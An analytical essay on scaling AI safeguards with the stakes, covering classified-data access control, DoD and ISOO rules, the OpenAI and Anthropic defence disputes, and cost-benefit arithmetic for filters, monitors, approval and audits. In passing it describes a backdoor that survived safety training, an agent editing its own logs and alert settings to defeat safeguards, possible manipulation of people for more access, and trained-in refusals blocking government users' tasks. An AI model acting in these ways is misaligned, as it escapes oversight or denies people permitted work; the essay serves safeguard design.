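Access control depends on documents being labeled correctly. If 40 analysts each ask 20 questions a day and the assistant uses 12 passages for each answer, it uses 9,600 passages a day. If one passage in a thousand is classified too low, about ten a day could reach someone who isn't authorized to see them.

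When an AI system drafts text for a reader with a lower clearance, an output filter can catch some leaks by searching the draft for code words or a "TOP SECRET" marking. This works for copied text but not for paraphrases.

Monitoring is more useful. Each night, software could compare the passages used for every answer with the permissions on the original reports. It would find the mistake only after the analyst had read the summary, but a day's delay is tolerable here because she has a clearance and a legal duty to keep secrets. The office can tell her what she saw and remind her not to repeat it, an option it wouldn't have if the reader were a stranger.

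Human approval adds less, because an officer can't judge whether the summary reveals too much unless she is entitled to read all twelve sources, and approvers miss many problems even when they have good information. Her time is better spent reviewing messages that leave the office.

An auditor can test access control by planting an invented report in a closed collection, such as one claiming that a port has painted its cranes orange. She then asks the system about the cranes from an account with no access to that collection. If the answer mentions orange paint, the access control has failed.

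### Harmless facts that are secret together

A naval base might have three unclassified documents: a contract to deepen a berth, an order for unusual spare parts, and a booking for 130 hotel rooms in March. Together they may reveal which submarine is coming and when, even though each is unremarkable by itself.

Ross Coffman, a retired US Army general who runs an AI company, told the news site ClearanceJobs that combining several sources of controlled unclassified information (CUI) can raise the classification of the result to Secret or higher. In its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, the US Department of Defense (2025) also tells those who plan data security to consider the risks of aggregating information.

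People could always combine documents, but it took time, and few people had a reason to read both the dredging contract and the hotel bookings. An assistant can do it in seconds when answering an innocent question like "What's happening at the base in March?" Access control doesn't prevent this, because the analyst is allowed to read all three documents. Officials also can't label every dangerous combination in advance, because a collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

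The office can limit how many collections the assistant may combine in one answer. It can also require a person trained in classification to review any draft that draws on several collections before the draft goes to a wider audience. Human approval would suit this step because such drafts should be fairly rare and the reviewer has knowledge that the software lacks.

DoD recommends that staff examine a system's outputs at least each time an official renews its authorisation, to see whether the system now needs a higher category. These reviews would catch a lasting change, such as an assistant that has gradually become a planning tool. But renewals can be years apart, so the reviews can't replace checking the drafts themselves.

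### Which systems may receive secrets

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the US National Archives, oversees how federal agencies protect classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI). In *Responsible Use of Classified National Security Information and Controlled Unclassified Information with Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of 30 March, ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering either kind into AI systems that are "Internet-enabled", connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or otherwise connected to environments without the right accreditation. Accreditation is an official finding that a system meets the rules for a particular kind of information.

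A strict reading of this would stop an agency from putting CUI in any outside company's cloud, although DoD approves commercial clouds for that purpose. The word "otherwise" suggests that ISOO intends the first two conditions as examples of unaccredited connections. An analyst can't be expected to settle this question alone, and ISOO advises agencies to involve their information, security, classification and CUI officials in deciding what an AI system may receive.

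ISOO also describes three designs. An "open" system adapts to new information, a "closed" one changes only when its developers change it, and a one-way system takes in outside information but keeps what users tell it inside a fixed boundary. These labels are a poor guide to the risk of disclosure, and the rule about connections is more useful. A model with no updates, which is ISOO's example of a closed system, could still send a secret to a stranger if it had a tool for sending messages.

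The one-way design would suit the intelligence office, whose analysts need public news as well as secret reports. A hidden instruction could still arrive with the news, but it would have no way to send secrets out. The office has to be careful about how it brings information in, though, because if the assistant searches the live web for "crane lifting capacity" and the port's name, the website's owner can see what interests the office. It would be safer to copy large numbers of pages into the network and let the assistant search the copies.

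### Contracting documents in ChatGPT

Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The agency had made an exception to let him use it. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only."

Most employees of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, weren't allowed to use ChatGPT. They had the department's own chatbot, and the department had set up most of its AI tools to keep documents from leaving federal networks. Gottumukkala had special permission to use ChatGPT, which CISA described as "short-term and limited", according to Senator Grassley's letter to him (Grassley, 2026).

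The uploads set off security alerts and led to a review by the department, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, which summarises Politico's account. ClearanceJobs concluded that the layered safeguards had worked as designed, which is a generous assessment. The monitoring detected the uploads, and without it the department might never have known about them. But the alerts could not retrieve the documents, and the exception had removed the barrier that would have kept them inside the department.

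The resulting harm is harder to judge. Uploading a file to ChatGPT doesn't publish it, so Coffman's claim that information in a commercial model "becomes accessible to all" is too strong. The security executive Ensar Seker told ClearanceJobs, more carefully, that an agency can't fully verify what happens to such data afterwards. Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents, which would have been a sensible first step.

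A narrower exception might have prevented the problem. The department could have allowed the ChatGPT website but blocked file uploads, or given the director a separate computer with no official documents on it. Either would have let him experiment without relying on his judgement about each file.

### How the Defense Department authorises AI systems

DoD published the current version of its guide in July 2025. Most of the guide is advice, and parts of the department can adapt it, but it is based on binding policies that apply to all DoD systems.

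Staff first categorise the system, much as civilian agencies do under FIPS 199. They then choose controls, test them, and compile the evidence for an authorising official. Nobody may run the system until this official accepts the remaining risk and grants an authorisation to operate. If some of the evidence is missing, the official can attach conditions to the authorisation, and staff must then record the gaps and a plan for closing them.

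The authorisation covers the system that hosts the model. The model needs only a security assessment, which staff add to the system's file along with the model's origin and test results. Adding a new model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorisation unless the official decides the risk has changed.

This saves much repeated work, since the servers, accounts and network may be the same. But a new model can respond differently to hidden instructions or use its tools in unexpected ways, so the official needs tests of the whole system with the new model in it. DoD says authorising officials aren't responsible for a model's performance, though performance should inform their decisions. An agent's performance failure can also be a security failure, such as when it sends a report to the wrong address.

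Monitoring is mandatory unless an authorising official accepts the risk of running an AI system without it, and documents and justifies the decision as an exception to policy. This is a good rule for a department that runs equipment in places with little power or no network. It also lets auditors see later who accepted the risk and why. DoD warns that an adversary could flood a system with queries to make monitoring more expensive, so monitoring needs protection too.

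The responsible cybersecurity team must review the controls at least once a year. This resembles the audit in the simple scale, but the team may be too close to the system to count as outside reviewers. The guide's main text does not require a person to approve individual actions. Under DoD policy, a separate directive covers weapons, and existing rules cover systems with the most tightly compartmented intelligence.

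DoD also uses "impact levels" to describe what a cloud service may hold:

| Impact level | Information the cloud may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information |
| 4 | CUI and other non-public unclassified information |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Information classified up to Secret |

The numbering has gaps because DoD merged the old levels 1 and 3 into neighbouring levels. A cloud service that has passed FedRAMP, the government's general security programme, qualifies for level 2 but needs further defence controls for level 4. The scale does not cover Top Secret systems.

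In June 2025, Anthropic's Claude received authorisation for levels 4 and 5, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Level 5 doesn't permit even Confidential reports. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which it had received after 18 months of vetting. That clearance let the company support classified projects but didn't authorise any system to hold classified information. An office that wants to use Claude with secret reports still has to get its own system authorised.

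### Uses that need extra care

Secrecy is only one source of risk in national security work. For example, a system that plans the canteen menu at a secret base may hold classified staffing figures but make no dangerous decisions. M-25-21, the White House memorandum that sorts federal AI by use, excludes national security systems. The Biden administration set separate rules for them in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2024).

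The framework prohibited some uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. They could not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only with rigorous testing and trained people in charge. They could not distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers.

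Other uses were presumed to be high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. They included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and producing finished intelligence analysis solely with AI. Agencies had to assess the risks and benefits of these uses, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against automation bias, and monitor the system regularly. Where feasible, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate it.

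The intelligence office's assistant would probably not have counted as high-impact if an analyst checked and rewrote its port assessment. If she only corrected the spelling, the assessment would in effect have been the assistant's work alone. The tier would depend on how carefully a person reviewed the output, as with federal hiring tools.

A chief AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year at a time but had to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The largest agencies also had to publish the number of waivers each year, so outsiders could notice a sudden rise without learning classified information.

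It is unclear whether the framework is still in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it and told officials to review the policies made under that order. Updates were to go through a National Security Council committee, whose decisions are often not public. In March 2026, ISOO listed M-25-21 and one of Trump's AI orders among its authorities, but not the framework. This is weak evidence that the framework has lapsed, since ISOO was writing about handling information, not about uses of AI. An agency should confirm the framework's status before relying on it, and could sensibly keep following its prohibitions in the meantime.

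### Who should watch the model

Monitoring an AI system that handles classified information gives the monitor access to some of that information, and blocking the system's outputs can interrupt the work. The US government and the companies that supply the models disagree about how much monitoring and blocking a supplier should be able to do.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with the US Department of Defense to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safeguards and can update its classifiers. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part.

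Anthropic had supplied DoD on different terms. Its Claude Gov models for national security customers had fewer restrictions than the public ones, but the contract still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The two arrangements compare as follows:

| | OpenAI's agreement | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on use | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and can update | A monitor that records risk scores but can't intervene |
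| What the company can see | Enough, OpenAI says, to verify its limits independently | Neither DoD's prompts nor the risk scores |
| Changes after deployment | OpenAI can change the classifiers | None until a new model replaces the old one |
| Role of company staff | Cleared engineers and researchers take part | Anthropic supplies the model and responds to feedback |

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than a usage policy because its safeguards run while people use the model. This is an advantage if the classifiers can recognise a violation, which may be difficult. A request to summarise 500 phone records looks much the same whether they belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters, and whether the surveillance is lawful may depend on a court order that the model never receives.

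The contract's wording is also narrower than the limits. It allows DoD to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract preserves today's rules even if the government later changes them, but the published wording specifies the version of only one rule, the 2023 directive on weapons. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted by the California court.

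DoD sees a supplier's influence as a danger in itself. Late in 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI reached its agreement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, a senior DoD official, wrote in a supporting memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. A false alarm that makes a model wrongly refuse a request is especially harmful when a commander needs an answer in two minutes.

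### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for the company. It found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once DoD has deployed it. DoD and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government had backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

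The government's remaining argument was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", partly because of the company's public criticism. The court concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. It noted that DoD could still choose another supplier.

In September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held that DoD had "ample support" for excluding Claude. They pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation had also left DoD unsure whether the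 model would work when needed. The majority held that DoD had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law at issue in Washington covers "any person" who may manipulate it, so it applies more easily to an American company that does not want to help an enemy.

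The courts also focused on different kinds of influence. Anthropic cannot control Claude Gov after delivery, but it shapes the model's behaviour beforehand through training. DoD's tests can find many unwanted refusals, though they can't cover every situation in a war. The California court described a case in which the model refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggested that it had acted maliciously.

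Training alone can't justify treating Anthropic as a special risk, because every supplier trains its models. OpenAI also runs safeguards that it can change during use, so if DoD's main worry were a supplier's technical power to interfere, OpenAI's arrangement should concern it more than Anthropic's. The clearest difference between the companies is that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not.

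On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling stands in the meantime. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes US firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

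The courts are deciding whether the government acted lawfully, not who should do the monitoring. That may depend on what the monitor is looking for. An intelligence office has good reason to find leaks and faulty summaries, and can investigate them without showing its secrets to a company. It has much less reason to look for unlawful surveillance that its own managers ordered. A supplier might report such surveillance, but it has commercial interests and may not know enough about an operation to judge it.

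As a possible compromise, the government could run the monitor on its own network, using classifiers from the supplier that nobody could update without a test. A cleared auditor from outside the department could then examine a sample of the flagged cases and tell the supplier whether its limits had been followed, without revealing the operations. This would give each side a way to check the other, although the supplier could no longer stop a violation immediately and the government would no longer be the only judge of its own conduct. Neither side has publicly proposed exactly this arrangement.

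### Cautious advice and rapid adoption

In May 2026 the Five Eyes security agencies advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By then, US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude for about two years. DoD awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the company's terms for DoD allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The NSA, which helped issue the advice, had reportedly begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026.

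The agencies may still be following their own advice. That advice concerns agents, and much of the government's use may consist of people asking questions and reading the answers. The agencies may also have protections that an ordinary company lacks, such as isolated networks and staff with security clearances. But a model that answers questions can become an agent once someone connects it to a tool, and the pressure to do so is strong. In January 2026, Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI.

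The intelligence office could get most of the benefit without letting its assistant send anything. The assistant would search with the analyst's permissions and write a draft on an isolated network. The analyst would check the draft, choose the recipients from an approved list and send it herself. For six messages a day to new addresses, this might take a few minutes.

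## Whether safeguards should rise with the stakes

People who favour graded safeguards think the intelligence office should spend a few minutes a day checking messages, but that the shop should not hire staff to check every chatbot reply. Their argument has four premises:

1. Safeguards cost money, time, privacy and attention.
2. Some AI systems can be expected to do far more harm than others.
3. People can judge the difference well enough before anything goes wrong.
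4. Extra safeguards prevent enough harm to repay their cost where the stakes are high, but not where they are low.

If all four are true, giving every system the same safeguards either wastes money on harmless systems or leaves dangerous ones exposed.

### What each safeguard is worth

A safeguard is worth adding if

expected harm that remains × share the safeguard prevents > cost of the safeguard

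Suppose the shop's chatbot, with no safeguards, would do about £4,000 of harm a year, mostly by promising refunds that the shop has to honour. The intelligence office has a 2 per cent chance each year of a leak that would cost £200 million, so its expected harm is £4 million a year, a thousand times the shop's. Assume that each safeguard prevents half of the harm left by those above it in the table. All these figures are invented, and the costs include those of delays and false alarms.

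| Safeguard | Shop: harm prevented | Shop: cost | Office: harm prevented | Office: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | £2,000 | £500 | £2,000,000 | £20,000 |
| Monitoring | £1,000 | £10,000 | £1,000,000 | £300,000 |
| Human approval | £500 | £60,000 | £500,000 | £150,000 |
| Regular audits | £250 | £5,000 | £250,000 | £100,000 |

Every safeguard is worth its cost at the office, but only the filter is worth its cost at the shop. The safeguards work equally well in both places, and most cost more at the office, so the office's higher stakes explain the difference.

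These are fairly thorough versions of each safeguard, and the shop could buy lighter ones. Having an employee read fifty chats every Friday might cost £400 a year, which is worth paying even if she prevents only a quarter of the £2,000 of harm that gets past the filter. The calculation therefore supports light monitoring at the shop and heavy monitoring at the office, a slight departure from the simple scale, which gives the lowest tier no monitoring.

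Any monetary value placed on a leak is crude, because people disagree about what an informant's life is worth. The head of the office might also reasonably spend more on safeguards than the expected harm, to avoid a disaster the office would not survive. Both considerations favour more safeguards where the stakes are highest, which strengthens the case for grading them.

### Costs other than money

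Safeguards vary a lot in cost. Anthropic's cheapest filter adds only about 1 per cent to computing costs, so every system might as well have it, whatever the stakes. Grading matters much more for safeguards that use people's time.

Unnecessary safeguards can also make a system less safe. Biologists have graded the safety of laboratories for decades, and *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project involving the World Health Organization, warns that biosafety rules don't always rest on clear evidence. Needless measures can overburden or distract staff, and unsound ones can give them a false sense of security.

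The most secure laboratories, for example, keep rooms at different air pressures so that any leaking air flows in a safe direction. *Maintaining differential pressure gradients does not increase safety inside modern BSL-4 laboratories* concludes that this doesn't help if the rooms are already airtight, because too little air leaks. Without the pressure differences, the laboratory would be simpler to run and less likely to break down. An approval prompt that nobody reads is similar because it takes up attention and looks like protection without providing any.

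### Small harms and many users

Suppose a chatbot on the scale of ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, and each week it gives one user in a thousand an answer that costs that person £1. The harm comes to £900,000 a week, or about £47 million a year, nearly twelve times the office's expected harm. A scheme that considered only the worst possible outcome of a single conversation might put this chatbot in the lowest tier.

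The example is a good reason to base tiers on total harm across all users. It doesn't show that all systems are equally dangerous, because the shop still has only £4,000 a year at stake.

Scale also affects which safeguards are worth buying. The expected harm is only a tenth of a penny per user per week, so paying people to approve replies would still cost far more than it saved. But an audit costs about the same however many people use the chatbot. If a £1 million audit prevented 5 per cent of the harm, it would save more than £2 million a year.

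The problem is harder when the harm is spread across many organisations. If 10,000 shops license the same faulty model and each loses £4,000 a year, they lose £40 million a year between them, but no single shop has reason to spend more than a few thousand pounds on the fault. The supplier could fix it for all of them, so suppliers need a tier that reflects all their customers' uses of a model.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem with models that anyone can download. A developer may defend a release by showing that it adds little to the risk from existing models, but many small increases can add up to a large one.

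### Judging the stakes in advance

The office's estimate of a 2 per cent chance of a leak is a guess, because nobody can reliably tell a 0.5 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance for a leak that has never happened. If the true figure were 0.5 per cent, the expected harm would be £1 million, and monitoring would prevent £250,000 of it at a cost of £300,000. Approval and audits would also cost more than they saved.

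Tiers can tolerate fairly large errors in estimates of harm, though. The office's harm is a thousand times the shop's, so someone could overestimate the shop's tenfold, underestimate the office's tenfold, and still rank them correctly. Misjudgements matter most for systems in the middle.

Organisations also have a reason to underestimate the stakes, since they pay for the safeguards. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 10.830.7 Graded approach* (2025) partly addresses this problem for contractors at the US Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. A contractor that grades its safety measures must document its reasons and submit them to the department.

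The same regulation bans grading in two areas. One is the "unreviewed safety question" process, which contractors use to check whether a change takes a facility beyond what the department has approved. The other is technical safety requirements, which set a facility's operating limits. The department clarified this ban in the Federal Register (2001) after people asked where they had to use grading.

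A similar rule for AI systems could require a new rating after any change like adding the office manager's email connector, even for a system in the lowest tier.

Even if a system is rated accurately, attackers can also bypass its safeguards by entering through a weaker system. If the shop runs its chatbot and payroll on the same server, someone who breaks in through the chatbot may reach the payroll without having to get past the payroll's safeguards.

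Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, describes a rule from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. If one system performs several safety functions, the whole system must meet the requirements of the most demanding function, unless the functions are sufficiently independent. Under this rule, the shop would have to protect the chatbot as strictly as the payroll or move the chatbot to a separate server, which is probably cheaper.

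Even with such rules, some ratings will be wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends methods that reduce both "the likelihood and consequences of improper grading". For AI systems, keeping basic logs in every tier would reduce the consequences by giving an organisation a chance to notice that it has rated a system too low.

### Layers with a shared blind spot

Suppose a filter misses 10 per cent of harmful cases, a monitor misses 20 per cent and a human approver misses 50 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of harmful cases get past all three:

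0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01

Now suppose one harmful case in twenty defeats all three. The case might be an ordinary-looking file with the wrong contents, sent to a permitted address. If the original miss rates apply to the other nineteen, about 6 per cent get through:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

If the original miss rates already include the shared cases, the answer is about 5.4 per cent. Either way, the shared blind spot accounts for most of the harm that gets through.

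A blind spot also affects what the office should buy next. Halving the approver's miss rate lowers the total only from about 6 to 5.5 per cent. Adding a fourth safeguard that catches half of all cases, including half of those the others all miss, lowers it to about 3 per cent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly think that research should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions from the rest over techniques that fail less often but in the same conditions.

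Dung and Mai give a more extreme example. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten if their failures always coincided. They compared seven ways of making models safe, mostly through training, with seven conditions under which these might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the same weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover filters, monitors or approvers, so it can't show how large the office's blind spot is.

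In one experiment, Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Several standard safety-training methods, used together, could fail to remove it.

Safeguards are more likely to share a blind spot if they use similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI writes, defends and tests. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, it may introduce a flaw, fail to guard against it and never test for it. The paper cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If this trend continues, a second model could become less useful as a check even as both models improve.

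A single event can also disable several safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb that fell from an aircraft. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one and the aircraft's break-up made two more ineffective. An AI agent that can edit its own log and alert settings could similarly defeat several safeguards.

By Rausand's strict test, a layer counts as independent only if someone can show that no common cause could make it fail along with another layer. An office whose filter, monitor and automatic approver all run on one supplier's model would have trouble showing this.

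Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful about layering in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up, and write that flawed layers can together give much stronger protection. Their example is infectious disease, which people limit with vaccines, masks and hand-washing. These measures work in different ways, so the comparison fits best if AI safeguards differ as much. Bengio and colleagues also include layers outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack.

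According to the report, companies increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters and monitors, but attackers still succeed at a high rate, and there is little evidence of how well the safeguards work across real uses. Layering safeguards may also do less against "systemic risks", such as AI's effects on jobs.

A blind spot raises the stakes at which extra safeguards are worth their cost. With the 10 per cent filter, adding a monitor and an approver prevents a further 9 per cent of the original harm if all three are independent. At the office's prices, the two additions cost £450,000 a year, so they pay for themselves if the expected harm exceeds £5 million. If the original miss rates include the shared cases, they prevent only about 4.6 per cent, and the expected harm has to be nearly £10 million. Both thresholds are above the office's £4 million because this filter is much better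 than the one in the table and leaves less harm for the other safeguards to prevent.

So the fourth premise is true only if the new safeguard catches cases that the existing ones miss. An organisation should test this before paying for the new safeguard, for example by running it on cases that got past the existing ones.

### Reactors, laboratories and emergency shutdowns

Other fields have been grading their safeguards for much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, as quoted by the Finnish research centre VTT, defines a graded approach as matching the strictness of controls, as far as practicable, to the likelihood and consequences of losing control.

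The IAEA's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Safety Requirements*, a 2023 guide for research reactors, describes a two-step process. Experts first put a reactor in a high, medium or low category, depending on whether an accident could cause a radiation hazard off the site, only on the site, or only in the reactor hall and connected areas. They then decide how strictly to apply each safety requirement, based on the importance of the equipment or activity it covers.

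Operators may not waive any requirement, even for the smallest reactor. But they can vary how rigorous an analysis is, how often they test and maintain equipment, how strict the approvals are, and how closely the work is supervised.

The simple scale leaves out whole safeguards in the lower tiers, while the nuclear version would give the shop a filter, light monitoring, a manager's approval at launch and a short yearly check. The nuclear version seems better, because it costs little and gives the shop something to build on if its chatbot gains new powers. But it shouldn't be taken too literally, since a system that takes no actions doesn't need a person to approve them.

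Biosafety has moved away from fixed tiers. It traditionally sorts laboratories into four levels, and *Microorganisms in Confined Habitats* gives the tuberculosis bacterium as an example for level 3. In December 2020 the WHO published a new edition of its laboratory manual that drops both these levels and its risk groups for microbes, according to UAB's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021).

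The risk of laboratory work depends on the procedure and the skill of the staff as well as on the microbe, but the WHO's old scheme had led people to assume that a microbe's risk group determined the level of laboratory it needed. The WHO still asks for stricter measures for riskier work, but staff now assess the particular work before choosing them. A company that sorts AI systems only by model makes a similar mistake, because the same model can answer questions about coats in one system and send secret reports in another.

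IEC 61508 has the most precise tiers. It assigns a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 to each safety function, such as shutting down a chemical plant in an emergency, and each level has a target failure rate. The last column of this table, which is not from the standard, shows how many random tests a function would have to pass, with no failures, to show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below the level's upper limit.

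| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Tests passed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

These rates apply to functions needed no more than about once a year. Equipment used more often has a limit on dangerous failures per hour instead.

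No published AI scheme appears to give each tier a target failure rate for its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk. Two of the frameworks they tabulate, from xAI and Magic, set thresholds using benchmark scores, but those scores measure what a model can do, not how often a safeguard fails.

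The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, proposes in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) that safeguards increase with how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one would need a safety audit, and a system with two would need a company assessment, approved by national authorities, showing that the risk of major harm is "below authorized levels". The proposal doesn't specify those levels.

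The numbers are missing for a good reason. The rates in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. According to the software company itemis, probabilities can't meaningfully describe faults in design or software, so the standard also requires stricter development methods at higher levels.

Most misses by an AI filter resemble software faults, in that a wording that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again. Attackers look for such wordings, so a filter that misses 1 in 100 test cases might miss nearly everything that one skilled attacker sends.

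A target could still be useful if it specified the test. A tier might require, for example, that ten experts, given 40 hours each, fail to get a secret report past the safeguards. The office would learn more from this than from a rule that only requires a filter, though the test wouldn't give a real-world failure rate.

### One strong baseline for every system

An organisation could avoid rating its AI systems by giving them all the same strong safeguards. Nobody would have a reason to argue for a lower tier, and a system that gained new capabilities would already have strong safeguards in place.

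Suppose a company has 100 systems. Five resemble the intelligence office's assistant and 95 resemble the shop's chatbot, with the costs and benefits in the first table. Giving the 95 harmless systems all four safeguards, instead of only a filter, would lose the company about £7 million a year. The company would gain about £1.2 million for each dangerous system it would otherwise have rated too low. Even if it had misjudged all five, it would gain only about £6 million, so giving every system all four safeguards would not be worth it.

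Human approval accounts for most of that loss. A baseline of filter, monitoring and audits would lose about £1.3 million on the harmless systems and gain £1.1 million for each dangerous system the company misjudged. It would be better than grading if the company misjudged at least two of its five dangerous systems, which is plausible.

The less money and staff time a safeguard requires, the stronger the case for including it in a baseline for all systems. Filters, basic logs and limits on access probably belong there, and people should spend their time on the systems that need it most. Microsoft's guidance comes close to this, with "must have" controls and selective human review.

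### Less access instead of more checks

The office could also reduce the harm its assistant can do. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends this for advanced AI because its researchers think methods for judging a model's capabilities are too immature to base governance on. They would instead control where people use a system, what it can do, and what permissions it has. For each possible action, they ask whether the task requires it and what else the action would make possible.

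Suppose a fixed list of recipients removes 90 per cent of the office's expected harm, leaving £400,000, and the filter prevents half of that. Monitoring would then prevent £100,000 of harm but cost £300,000, and human approval and audits would also cost more than they saved. A cheap restriction could make three expensive safeguards unnecessary, which is a strong reason to consider restricting access first.

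The 90 per cent figure is invented. A list of recipients also doesn't stop a summary from revealing an informant to the wrong analyst. Restrictions can remove useful functions too. For example, the office may need to warn a ministry that isn't on the list, and someone will then ask for an exception.

Apollo Research expects this pressure to grow as companies find more uses for capable systems. It also warns that future systems might manipulate people into granting them more access. Restricting access therefore doesn't entirely replace audits, because someone has to check occasionally that the restrictions are still in place. The approach also requires judging the stakes, since Apollo Research begins by asking whether a system will operate in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure or the military.

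### Grading each action

A company can grade individual actions as well as whole systems, which makes approval much cheaper. Suppose the office pays £150,000 a year for approvers who review every tool call. If only one call in fifty could do serious harm and the approvers review only those, the cost falls to £3,000, or £30,000 if they spend ten times as long on each. The expected harm needed to justify the cost of approval falls by the same proportion.

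The software still has to sort the calls correctly, and harm can build up over many permitted actions. The WHO's current approach to laboratories is a fair model, because staff assess the risks of each kind of work but follow core safety rules in all of it.

### When no safeguard is good enough

An organisation that grades safeguards can always add another, which may tempt it to think that enough safeguards make any system acceptable. It should deploy a system only if

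benefit > harm that remains + cost of the safeguards

In the first table, the office's four safeguards leave £250,000 of expected harm and cost £570,000, so the assistant has to be worth more than £820,000 a year. With 40 analysts, that is £20,500 each. If an analyst costs the office £100,000 a year, the assistant has to save each of them a little over a day a week.

The condition is much harder to meet when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing £100 billion of harm. If its safeguards have a blind spot of one harmful case in twenty, and 6 per cent of harmful cases get past them in total, the expected harm is £60 million a year. If the blind spot is one case in five, the expected harm is more than £200 million a year. An organisation that can't tell how large the blind spot is shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

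Some schemes include a point at which development or deployment stops. Under the 2025 version of Meta's framework, the company would not release a model it rated "high" risk and would stop developing one it rated "critical". The Future of Life Institute would prohibit systems that use more than a set amount of computing power until governments agreed to raise the limit. Apollo Research says organisations should be prepared to give up deployments with unacceptable risks.

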